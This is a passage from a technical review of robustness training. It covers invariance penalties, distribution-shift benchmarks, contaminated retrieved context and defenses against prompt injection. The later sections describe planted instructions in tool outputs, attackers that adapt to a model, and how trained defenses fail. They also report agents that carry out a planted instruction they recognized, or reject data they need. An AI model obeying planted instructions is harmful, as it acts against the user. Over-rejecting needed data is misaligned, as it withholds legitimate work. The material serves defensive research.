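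The nonlinear result is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. In one setting with 100 environmental features, the predictor can be built so that at most about four training inputs in a million fall outside the region where it uses only invariant features. The IRM penalty depends on the square of that fraction, so it is almost zero.

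On test data far enough from all the training environments, nearly every input falls outside the region. If the environmental features also point strongly enough in the wrong direction there, the predictor's error rate approaches or exceeds 97.5%. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the training objective barely penalizes it, but not that training would find it. Training environments that cover the whole range of possible conditions would prevent the failure, but ordinary training or group DRO should then do about as well as IRM.

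### A zero penalty for a model that uses color

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can miss the invariant predictor even in the two-input version of Colored MNIST. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time. Color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test. The table shows squared-error loss with unlimited data, where always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5.

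| Method | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The original constraint selects the digit rule, but IRMv1 relies on color more than ordinary training does. Its prediction always has the sign indicated by the digit, with magnitude 0.956 when digit and color agree and 0.294 when they conflict. The IRMv1 penalty is zero whenever the average of prediction × label equals the average squared prediction. Here both averages are 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second, so the penalty is zero even though the model uses color.

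All three predictors choose the same class for every input, so the failure in this example affects their confidence but not their accuracy. More environments of the same kind do not fix it. IRMv1 selects the digit rule only if color's average rate of disagreement across the training environments is between about 29% and 71%. Adding one environment at 42% would raise the average just to the lower limit.

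The effect is smaller in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained a simple network on actual images under these conditions, IRMv1 and ordinary training produced about the same test loss. The failure was clearer with a network that processed shape and color separately.

Limited data cause another problem, because random variation makes every feature look slightly unstable. In a case with three environments where IRM should succeed, changing the disagreement rates by half a percentage point or less leaves always predicting zero as the only solution that satisfies the strict IRMv1 constraint. A moderate λ can tolerate some of this variation, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its value.

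### Repairs and proofs

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) traces the failure to IRMv1 checking an equation within each environment but never comparing the environments directly. Huh and Baidya's alternative, MRI-v1, requires the average of prediction × label to be the same in every environment. In the example above, IRMv1's solution fails this test because its averages are 0.698 and 0.665, while the digit rule passes with 0.64 in both environments. For linear problems, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all the shortcuts if there are more environments than shortcut features, the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result.

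*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also finds that IRMv1 doesn't reliably produce invariance. It proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the training distributions to simulate a more varied set of environments.

These repairs address a real fault in IRMv1, but they don't exclude the majority rule. The average of prediction × label is 1 in both the r = 20% and r = 40% environments, so the rule passes Huh and Baidya's test too. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both, so there is no difference between the penalties to extrapolate.

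The original form of IRM does have a proof of optimality. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that solving the constrained problem minimizes the worst-case loss over all environments, seen and unseen, under four conditions:

- Every feature that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all the others.
- The training data cover the full range of the truly invariant inputs.
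- The representation has more dimensions than those inputs.
- The probability of each outcome changes continuously with those inputs.

For classification, the last condition becomes a requirement that the invariant inputs always leave more than one label possible. The proof assumes an exact solution and does not cover IRMv1.

The first condition rules out the album example, because the majority answer is invariant at 20% and 40% but not at 80%. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that this condition doesn't hold in general, and that no one yet knows which training environments would guarantee it in their setting. The classification condition is also awkward for factual questions, because only one label is possible if the invariant evidence settles the answer.

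### Making the losses equal

Risk extrapolation aims for equal losses across environments instead of a shared optimal classifier. Its simpler version, V-REx, comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) and minimizes

Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(Rᵉ)

V-REx is based on the idea that if the loss hardly changes between training environments, it should also change little when the same kind of shift grows. It reached 68.7% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, slightly more than IRMv1's 66.9%, with settings also informed by the test data. On four DomainBed datasets, it performed about as well as ordinary training.

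V-REx extrapolates linearly, which suits Colored MNIST, where the test distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions. The majority rule has zero loss at r = 20% and r = 40%, so linear extrapolation gives zero loss at r = 80%, but the rule's actual error rate there is 100%.

Random replacement makes exact extrapolation possible in theory but not in practice. With five passages, the distribution at a replacement probability of 80% is a weighted sum of the distributions at 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. One of the weights is 336, so even a small error in measuring the corresponding loss would make the estimate useless.

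V-REx also works poorly when some environments are inherently harder, as prompts with few good passages usually are. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 5% on clean prompts and 30% at r = 95%. If β is above 16, a model with 30% error on both scores better on the V-REx objective than a model that achieves the lowest error on each. The model with 30% error on both would fail the requirement that robustness training not make answers worse on clean context. IRM handles this case better because its constraint allows losses to differ between environments.

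*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) slightly changes the penalty by taking the square root of the variance, and shows in experiments that this can find an invariant predictor under certain conditions. The new penalty still favors equal losses, so it does not remove the conflict with clean performance.

### Invariance penalties for language models

In the closest published use, *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on retrieved documents and penalized the variance of the loss across retrieval conditions. They call this IRM, but the penalty is the one from V-REx. The environments can include documents known to contain the answer, top search results and deliberately altered documents, so they differ in the quality and kind of context, not in r within a prompt.

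The penalty helped the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave exactly the reference answer to 46.7% of questions on average, compared with 41.7% for the best other training method. More than half of that gain came from one of the four question sets. The penalty slightly hurt the newer Llama-3-8B, which scored 46.9% with it and 49.2% when simply trained on the top search result.

Ding and colleagues also trained on one question set and tested on the other three. Training on randomly chosen retrieved documents did about as well as training with the penalty, differing by less than one point. They suggest that the penalty may interfere with learning from clean and relevant input when a model is already robust.

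In safety training, the environments can be different wordings of the same request. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that a plain variance penalty can close the gap between wordings by making the model worse on the easier one. Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization, picks a version of each task that a program can check, such as a multiple-choice question, and treats its loss as a fixed target:

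Σ over other versions c of (R_c − R_anchor)²

The gradient ignores changes in R_anchor, so the penalty cannot reduce the gap by directly lowering the anchor's performance. Compared with strong baselines, this method improved accuracy across versions of familiar tasks by 12.7% and consistency on unfamiliar ones by 33.5%. It could also suit contamination, with the clean prompt as the anchor and contaminated versions of that prompt compared against it. It would protect clean performance better than V-REx does, but it would not penalize the majority rule at 20% and 40% contamination, where the rule performs as well as it does on the clean prompt.

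Other recent work uses the idea more loosely. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) treats categories of reasoning error as environments, but mainly to explain why training on varied wrong solutions helps. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses IRM and V-REx as baselines for finding directions inside a model that correspond to concepts.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) proposes asking a model the same question under different personas, framings or languages and keeping what the answers have in common. It warns that these answers are not independent, since they can all repeat an error from the model's training data.

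No published study appears to use contamination ratios as the environments for an invariance penalty. A fair test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same prompts at r = 20% and r = 40%, apply the penalty to only one copy, and test both at 60% and 80%. If the false passages agree with one another and look as credible as the true ones, the penalty should make little difference. A second pair of models, trained on passages replaced at random with the same two probabilities, would show whether the penalty helps when the majority is sometimes wrong in training.

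## What benchmarks of distribution shift show about unseen conditions

Researchers have tested invariance penalties much more widely on images than on retrieved text. In the image tests, methods designed for new conditions rarely beat ordinary training, and the choice of validation data sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. These results can't show how a language model will handle a new contamination ratio, but they suggest how to test it properly.

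### Ordinary training in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a test suite for comparing methods on equal terms. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. Each run trains on all but one domain and tests on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried each method with 20 random choices of settings for each left-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

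The table shows percent accuracy on hidden domains. CORAL is a method that makes the averages and covariances of a network's features match across domains.

| Method | All seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
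| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

The best of the eight specialized methods beat ordinary training by 0.2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that ordinary training beat the best previously published averages on all four datasets they compared. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from weak baselines.

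The results in the Colored MNIST columns depend on the validation data, which are examples kept out of training and used to choose a model's settings. If these examples come from the training domains, color often predicts their labels as it does in training, so choosing settings this way favors models that rely on color. IRM clearly leads only when the validation data come from the test domain, and a developer would not normally have such data. Even then, its advantage depends on this one dataset, because on the other six IRM averages about 1.8 points less than ordinary training.

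*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the same problem during training. Versions of a model that scored well on validation data from the training domains often did badly on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

This applies to contamination ratios. If a developer trains and validates at 20% and 40%, a model that follows the majority of passages will score very well. Holding out each ratio in turn doesn't reveal this reliance on the majority, because the majority is right at both.

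DomainBed also includes Rotated MNIST, which shows digits at six angles from 0° to 75°. The angle is a numerical parameter somewhat like r. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 99% when the angle left out of training lay between two training angles, but 95.6% when it was 0° and 96.7% when it was 75°. The error rate was three to four times as high at the ends of the range. A test of new ratios should therefore report interpolation and extrapolation separately.

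Later work raises doubts about how new some of the hidden domains are. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that overlap between training and test data strongly affects results on two DomainBed datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, but matters much less on a third, Terra Incognita.

### Real shifts in WILDS

DomainBed's shifts are partly artificial. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as a new hospital or a new camera location. Four of them illustrate the results:

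| Task and measure | What changes at test | Score without the shift | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor detection, accuracy | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animal identification, F1 | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Code completion, accuracy | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comment detection, worst-group accuracy | Weight of each demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

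The specialized methods helped substantially only on the toxic comments test. All the demographic groups in that test also appear in training, so only their weights change, and group DRO was designed for that problem. IRM improved results there because its implementation showed the model more examples from small groups. A contamination ratio absent from training is more like a hospital absent from training, and neither method helped with new hospitals.

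These results don't show how often shifts cause harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large drops in performance. They left out several shifts in product and business reviews that had only modest effects.

A score can fall under a new condition because the condition is harder, not because it is unfamiliar. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to detect there even for a model trained on local images. In police data from New York, a model's accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the gaps. A low score at a contamination ratio of r = 95% could likewise reflect difficulty, since the model has little good evidence to work with. The fairest comparison for a model that never saw that ratio is therefore a model trained at 95%.

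In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that choosing settings on a third set of domains, such as cameras used in neither training nor test, worked as well as or better than choosing them on validation data from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that hiding a training domain for validation usually worked worse in DomainBed. The results may differ because WILDS has many more domains (323 camera locations, for instance), so its validation domains are more likely to resemble the test domains.

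Shifts can also compound. On satellite images, an accuracy gap between world regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. Similarly, a model could cope with a new ratio or a new document format alone but fail when both change.

### When accuracy rises together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models that do better under familiar conditions often do better under new ones too. They trained more than 3,000 image models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy after a shift. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line when both axes used a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for a new version of the ImageNet test set and 98.4% for satellite images. Where this pattern holds, a developer can make progress without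 seeing the new conditions.

Accuracy still falls after these shifts, but by a predictable amount. To explain this, Miller and colleagues analyze two classes of points with Gaussian noise around their centers. The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centers in a random direction. With many dimensions, accuracy before and after the shift then satisfies

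Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. If α/γ = 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 99% falls to about 94.8%. Changing a model's size, settings or training time usually moved it along the line, not off it. Pretraining on other images changed the relationship for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images.

There are important exceptions:

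- **Tumor images from a new hospital.** Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one.
- **Gaussian noise added to small photographs.** The line explained only 44% of the variation, but 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.
- **Shifts chosen by an adversary.** The proof assumes that the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the models, so it fails if someone picks the direction after studying them.

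Colored MNIST is an even clearer exception, because the models that rely most on color do best in training and worst at test. With contaminated context, better results at 40% contamination should mean better results at 80% if models differ mainly in how well they evaluate each passage, but the relationship could reverse if they differ in how much they follow the majority of passages. Plotting the scores of many fine-tuned models at one ratio against their scores at another would show which relationship holds, but none of the retrieval studies discussed so far includes such a plot.

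### New kinds and new amounts of image noise

An image study comes closer to the question of contaminated context. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted images into 16 categories. Each network did better than people on the distortion it was trained on, but this did not always carry over to similar distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored near chance on uniform noise.

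Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on eight kinds of distortion did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on a ninth, where chance was about 6%. A network trained directly on the ninth scored more than 70%. Yunis and colleagues had more encouraging results with language models, where training on diverse refused requests helped with new types of request. But Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text before fine-tuning. They also used the same levels of distortion in training and testing, so their result doesn't show whether the training carries over to new amounts of distortion.

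In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) studied denoisers, which estimate an original image from a copy with random noise added. They trained several types of denoiser on limited ranges of noise levels, and all did badly outside those ranges. In one example, the noise had a standard deviation of at most 10 in training and 90 at test, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

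For any particular noisy image y, the output of such a network has the form

f(y) = Aᵧy + bᵧ

where the matrix Aᵧ and the constant bᵧ depend on which of the network's units are active. Within the training range, bᵧ was small. Outside it, bᵧ grew dramatically and performance collapsed. Mohan and colleagues therefore removed every additive constant from the network. The rest of the network consists of multiplications and a step that sets negative numbers to zero, so multiplying the input by a positive number c just multiplies the output by c:

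f(cy) = c · f(y)

After this change, the networks worked well far beyond the noise levels they had trained on. The equation helps explain why. Dividing an image with noise of 90 by nine gives an image with noise of 10 and one-ninth of the contrast, so the network can treat an unfamiliar noise level as a familiar one in a fainter picture. It still has to recover that fainter picture, which it could learn to do from the many low-contrast areas in ordinary photographs.

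*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the same principle to a more modern network. So the right architecture can make a network extrapolate when the training data alone did not.

### What a similar repair would need in a language model

Removing additive constants from a language model would not have the same effect, because multiplying its input by a constant doesn't change how many passages are bad. A comparable fix would need an operation that turns an unfamiliar ratio into a familiar one and changes the correct answer in a known way. It would also need an architecture whose output changes in exactly that way when the operation is applied to its input.

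The natural candidate is deletion. Removing a bad passage should leave the answer unchanged:

f(good passages + bad passage) = f(good passages)

A model with this property would give the same answer at 95% contamination as at 0%, provided the good passages were the same. One way to build it would be to weight each passage using only the question and that passage, and to give rejected passages a weight of exactly zero. With even a small positive weight, bad passages would gain influence as their share grew. If each bad passage got 5% of the weight of a good one, ten bad passages in twenty would have about 5% of the total influence, but nineteen in twenty would have 49%.

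This would work only if bad passages are recognizable without comparing them to other passages, because a weight based on disagreement between passages can change when one of them is deleted. The useful passages must also remain available together, which is difficult in RobustRAG because it reads each passage separately.

A more basic difference from denoising is that the scaling rule holds whatever the network has learned, while the deletion rule helps only if the model has learned which passages are bad. An architecture could stop mistakes from depending on the contamination ratio, but it couldn't stop the model from misjudging a new kind of passage.

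### Retrieval benchmarks with adjustable noise

The 2025 survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* found no widely used benchmark for robustness to bad retrieved text, so researchers were building their own datasets. Several newer tests let the experimenter set the amount of noise, but those described below do not reserve some ratios for training and others for testing.

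*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* has the cleanest control of the contamination ratio, but it tests only untuned models. It also rates the confidence of wrong answers from 0 to 2, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. GPT-4o's wrong answers were 1.17 points more confident with one false passage than with only clean passages, and 1.61 points more confident with three false passages.

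Luo and colleagues also test only untuned models. They take the random distractors for each question from the on-topic distractors for other questions, which makes it harder for a model to tell the two kinds apart by style.

*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* reports only a slight decline as random documents rise to about 70% of the set. It varies the test conditions without similarly varying the training conditions. Wang and colleagues, who developed ARMOR, vary the contamination ratio by having a language model write five paraphrases of each useful document. This makes low ratios easy to construct, but prompts with lower ratios also repeat the correct answer more often.

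Some recent training recipes fix the amount of noise, so they would be good starting points for a test with held-out ratios. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces the second half of the retrieved list with partly relevant and irrelevant documents. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) mixes three noise documents with the useful ones, so r is 75% for a question with one useful document and 60% for a question with two.

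### A test with held-out ratios

A proper test would train copies of one model at different contamination ratios and test every copy at every ratio. With twenty passages per prompt, the test ratios could run from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. Four copies could train at 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% respectively. A fifth could train only below 20% and above 80%, to test interpolation across the gap, and a sixth could train on every ratio as a reference. Three runs of each would take 18 rounds of fine-tuning, which is practical for small models with LoRA.

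Let A(s, t) be the score at ratio t after training at ratio s, and U(t) the untuned model's score. The share of the training gain that carries over is

[A(s, t) − U(t)] / [A(t, t) − U(t)]

Suppose a model trained at a 40% contamination ratio scores 75 at that ratio and 62 at 95%. At 95%, a matched model, trained at that ratio, scores 70 and the untuned model scores 50. The first model's score drops 13 points between the two ratios, but 5 of those points reflect a harder test, since the matched model scores 70. At 95%, it gains 12 points over the untuned model, which is 60% of the matched model's 20-point gain. Researchers should also publish the raw scores, because the matched model isn't always the best one, as the math problems with light and hard distractors showed.

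**Count and length.** Since r can't change on its own, three sets of prompts should hold different things fixed in turn:

| What stays fixed | r = 20% | r = 50% | r = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty passages in total | 16 good, 4 bad | 10 good, 10 bad | 4 good, 16 bad |
| Four good passages | 4 good, 1 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 16 bad |
| Four bad passages | 16 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 1 good, 4 bad |

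If only the ratio matters, scores within each column should be about the same. Rerunning the last two rows with neutral padding to make every prompt the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of count.

The bad passages in a prompt should contain different errors, with a separate condition in which they all repeat the same error. Good and bad passages should come from the same writers, use the same source names and appear in the same range of positions. The good passages should not all be paraphrases of one document.

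Training should leave out at least one document format and one kind of bad content. Misrahi and colleagues found that distractor training helped reliably only against the type of noise the model was trained on, so success with random documents does not show that a model will resist other kinds of bad content. Tests should present the held-out formats and kinds first at a ratio used in training and then at a new ratio, in case the shifts compound.

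Comparing each tuned model with the untuned model shows whether training helped. Each model should also answer without any passages, because a tuned model that scores the same at 95% contamination as it does with no context is probably ignoring the one good passage. A copy tuned only on clean prompts would show how much of the gain comes from learning the answer style.

The developer should fix all settings before testing on the held-out ratios. For a model trained at 20% and 40% contamination, the developer could validate at 30% and keep 60%, 80% and 95% for the test. Validating at 60% would help reject models that follow the majority of passages, but the settings would then be chosen using a case where false passages outnumber true ones, so those results should be reported in a separate column.

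With 100 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points, which could hide most of the differences between neighboring contamination ratios. With 2,000 questions, it is about one point. Using the same questions in every condition also makes small differences easier to detect. This let Luo and colleagues detect the small extra effect of on-topic distractors with only 270 questions.

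## Attackers who adapt to the trained model

A test with held-out ratios doesn't show how a model copes with an attacker who studies its behavior after training and picks conditions to make it fail. Training against planted instructions works well on attacks fixed in advance but much less well on attacks that someone revises until they succeed. Two methods from 2026 narrow this gap in small models. In a November 2026 evaluation, attacks still succeeded against the most robust frontier model in about a third of scenarios.

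### The worst case instead of the average

Suppose a model answers wrongly 2% of the time at nineteen contamination ratios and 90% of the time at a twentieth. Its average error rate across the twenty ratios is 6.4%, but an attacker who can set the ratio can make the model answer wrongly 90% of the time.

Group DRO over every ratio would guard against an attacker's choice of ratio, but the attacker also chooses the format and the wording, and no training set can include every wording. In practice, the ratio may be the hardest of the three for the attacker to control, because someone who owns one web page can't easily supply twenty passages.

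Attackers can also try again, so a 1% success rate on a fixed list of attacks is not very reassuring. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78% after 150 attempts and 96% after 320. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from failures should do better than this, while one who keeps trying variations on a bad idea may do worse.

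### Training against planted instructions

*LocalAlign* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes the main methods for training a model to keep instructions and data apart. One of them, StruQ, puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate fields, marked by reserved tokens that an attacker cannot insert. It then uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss to train the model to answer the trusted instruction, both on clean prompts and on prompts with another instruction planted in the data field.

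SecAlign adds the answer that the attacker wants, and trains the model to prefer the correct answer to it. With π as the model in training, π₀ as a frozen copy from before training, and σ as the logistic function, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log π(correct)/π₀(correct) − log π(attacker's)/π₀(attacker's) ] )

All the probabilities are conditional on the contaminated prompt. The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and falls as the correct answer becomes more probable than it was at the start, or the attacker's answer less probable. The coefficient β controls how strongly the loss responds to a given change. Meta-SecAlign, a later version, varies the position of the planted instruction so that the model can't learn a fixed location for it. It also uses the model's own answers as targets, which reduces the harm to the model's other abilities.

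The weakness is in the examples, which use templates and hand-written goals that are often unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user asks for a true-or-false answer about whether a forecast indicates sun, and the planted instruction asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98. The model can learn to reject 98 without learning much about more plausible wrong answers. This resembles the shortcuts that Wang, Jiang and colleagues found in role-separation training.

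On new prompts from the source used in training, the most successful of several fixed attacks worked against Llama-3.1-8B 89.4% of the time without a defense, 9.1% with StruQ and 1.4% with Meta-SecAlign. On questions about research papers, which were not in the training data, the rate with Meta-SecAlign was 45.0%. Much of the protection was therefore lost when the type of prompt changed, even though the attacks had not been adapted to the model.

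### Static and adaptive tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defenses, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should be tested against attackers who know its design and have plenty of computing power, as is standard in computer security.

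He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks on agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or banking software. In their tests, only the adaptive attacks queried the target. For each defense, they took the success rate of the most successful attack of each type, then averaged these rates across defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

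These averages don't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the two tests used different cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that He and colleagues chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable. Comparing each defense with the undefended model on the same cases avoids most of this problem. The next table makes this comparison for Qwen3-4B, using averages over five static and six adaptive attacks.

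| Defense | Static success | Adaptive success | Reduction, static | Reduction, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 32.1 | – | – |
| PIGuard, a filter on retrieved text | 3.3 | 33.8 | 90% | None |
| MELON, which compares two runs of the agent | 3.9 | 20.8 | 88% | 35% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5 | 12.5 | 89% | 61% |
| RETA, He and colleagues' method | 2.9 | 2.9 | 91% | 91% |

All four defenses look about equally effective against static attacks. Against adaptive attacks, the filter is useless and Meta-SecAlign keeps about two thirds of its effect. A developer choosing among them on static results would have had almost no way to tell which would still work against adaptive attacks.

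### Checking each action against the user's task

He and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. The first is that existing defenses check whether retrieved text looks or behaves like a known attack, but the attacker controls that text and can reword it without changing the attack's goal. The attacker can't change the user's request, so a defense should instead check whether the agent's next action follows from that request.

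Their other explanation is that the training attacks are too similar to one another. Training a second model to generate attacks may not fix this, because such a model tends to repeat one approach that works. When He and colleagues added generated attacks to the training data, most of the generated attacks followed two templates. Attacks from a family outside the training data then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%, so the extra training had made the model slightly more vulnerable to them.

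RETA, short for reasoning-enabled task alignment, addresses both problems. In its first stage, an attacking model earns a reward for each success against the undefended model and another for novelty. To measure novelty, a language model summarizes the strategy behind each attack, and a judge scores from 1 to 5 how well a dictionary of earlier strategies explains it. The reward is

novelty = 1 − (score − 1)/4

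Repeating a familiar strategy therefore earns no reward, even if the wording is very different. The dictionary is updated every 50 training steps with successful strategies that it had explained poorly.

In the second stage, the defending model trains against the successful attacks. Before each action, it writes out whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether its planned action follows from the user's request alone. It earns separate rewards for not carrying out the planted task, for finishing the user's task, and for the quality of this reasoning. Without the reward for finishing the user's task, an agent that refused everything would score well.

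The test is a fairly demanding one for generalization. Training used shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, while the tests used Slack, banking, office and travel tasks with other families of attack. Of the 40 adaptive cases, the hardest attack succeeded in:

- 23 with no defense
- 20 after reinforcement learning on static attacks only
- 7 after training on the generated attacks
- 3 with the full method

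The drop from 20 to 7 is strong evidence that the training attacks matter, but the drop from 7 to 3 could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for 3 in 40 runs is about 2% to 20%. It is also uncertain how much the novelty reward adds on its own. After five rounds of attack generation in one experiment, a held-out attack succeeded 20% of the time with the reward and 25% without it.

RETA can make a model less useful even when it keeps attack rates low. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B with RETA finished the user's task in 55.8% of cases, compared with 57.5% with no defense and 69.2% with Meta-SecAlign. That was the lowest rate of any defense compared, although RETA had the highest on Llama-3.1-8B. On clean tasks, both models with RETA scored within about three percentage points of their undefended versions. He et al. found that the model sometimes rejects data it needs, such as a payment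 detail in a document the user asked it to read. It also sometimes recognizes a planted instruction and carries it out anyway. RETA also takes extra time because the model writes out its reasoning at every step.

### Wrong answers close to the right one

Gong and colleagues address a different weakness in training, where the attacker's goals are too easy to tell apart from the correct answer. If the correct answer to the forecast question is "True", LocalAlign trains against an instruction whose answer is "False" rather than one whose answer is 98. In a product recommendation, the equivalent would be an instruction to name a rival product.

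The method starts with a model already trained with Meta-SecAlign. For each example, the model writes a new instruction of the same general type as the user's, which can be answered from the same data but has a different answer. This instruction goes into the data, and training makes the model prefer the correct answer to the user's instruction over the answer to the planted one.

Some of these examples are harder than others, so LocalAlign gives them different weights. The margin m is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the attacker's. For each example, the coefficient β in the SecAlign loss becomes

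β = 0.1 · exp(tanh((μ − m)/s))

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the current batch. An example with a smaller margin than average gets a larger β, but tanh keeps every value between about 0.04 and 0.27, so no single example can dominate.

This approach takes far less compute than searching for the most damaging wording of every planted instruction. Gong and colleagues estimate that such a search would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, roughly 6,400 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, which took 2.5 hours on two GPUs.

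The table shows attack success on datasets not in the training data. The first number in each cell is for the most successful of several fixed attacks, and the second is for versions adapted to this family of defenses.

| Model and test set | Untuned | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, research papers | 83.0 / 87.0 | 45.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 74.0 / 78.0 | 44.0 / 55.0 | 8.0 / 23.0 |
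| Llama-3.1-8B, agent tasks | 81.1 / 73.8 | 13.5 / 6.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, agent tasks | 76.0 / 80.0 | 43.5 / 68.2 | 4.6 / 15.7 |

These are large gains, and the choice of examples explains much of them. When Gong and colleagues kept the rest of the method but went back to the standard examples, attack success on Llama's agent tasks rose from zero to 21.5%. The attacks in the table are less adapted than those in He and colleagues' tests. They take account of how the defenses work, but nobody revised them case by case in response to the model. The 23% on HotpotQA is especially concerning for RAG, since any of the passages that a question draws on could contain the planted text.

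Gong and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as small, with no score more than about 2 points below Meta-SecAlign's. The loss is larger when compared with the undefended model. Qwen3-4B fell from 56.7% to 49.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.3% to 73.9% on a test of following precise instructions. Most of each drop came from the Meta-SecAlign stage. Other scores hardly changed, and Llama's MMLU-Pro score rose by about 2 points.

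Resistance to planted instructions also gives little protection against false passages. When the attacker corrupted the evidence without adding any instruction, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against the undefended model, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign. This makes sense because both methods teach a model whose instructions to follow, and a false claim, such as a wrong album title, contains no instruction.

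### Frontier models in November 2026

Larger models now resist almost all the static attacks in standard tests. To see whether this means prompt injection is solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven models at Google DeepMind against an automated adaptive attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker had up to 320 attempts to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

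Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust, resisting the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, those figures were 34% and 10%. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted all 320 attempts in only 1% of scenarios.

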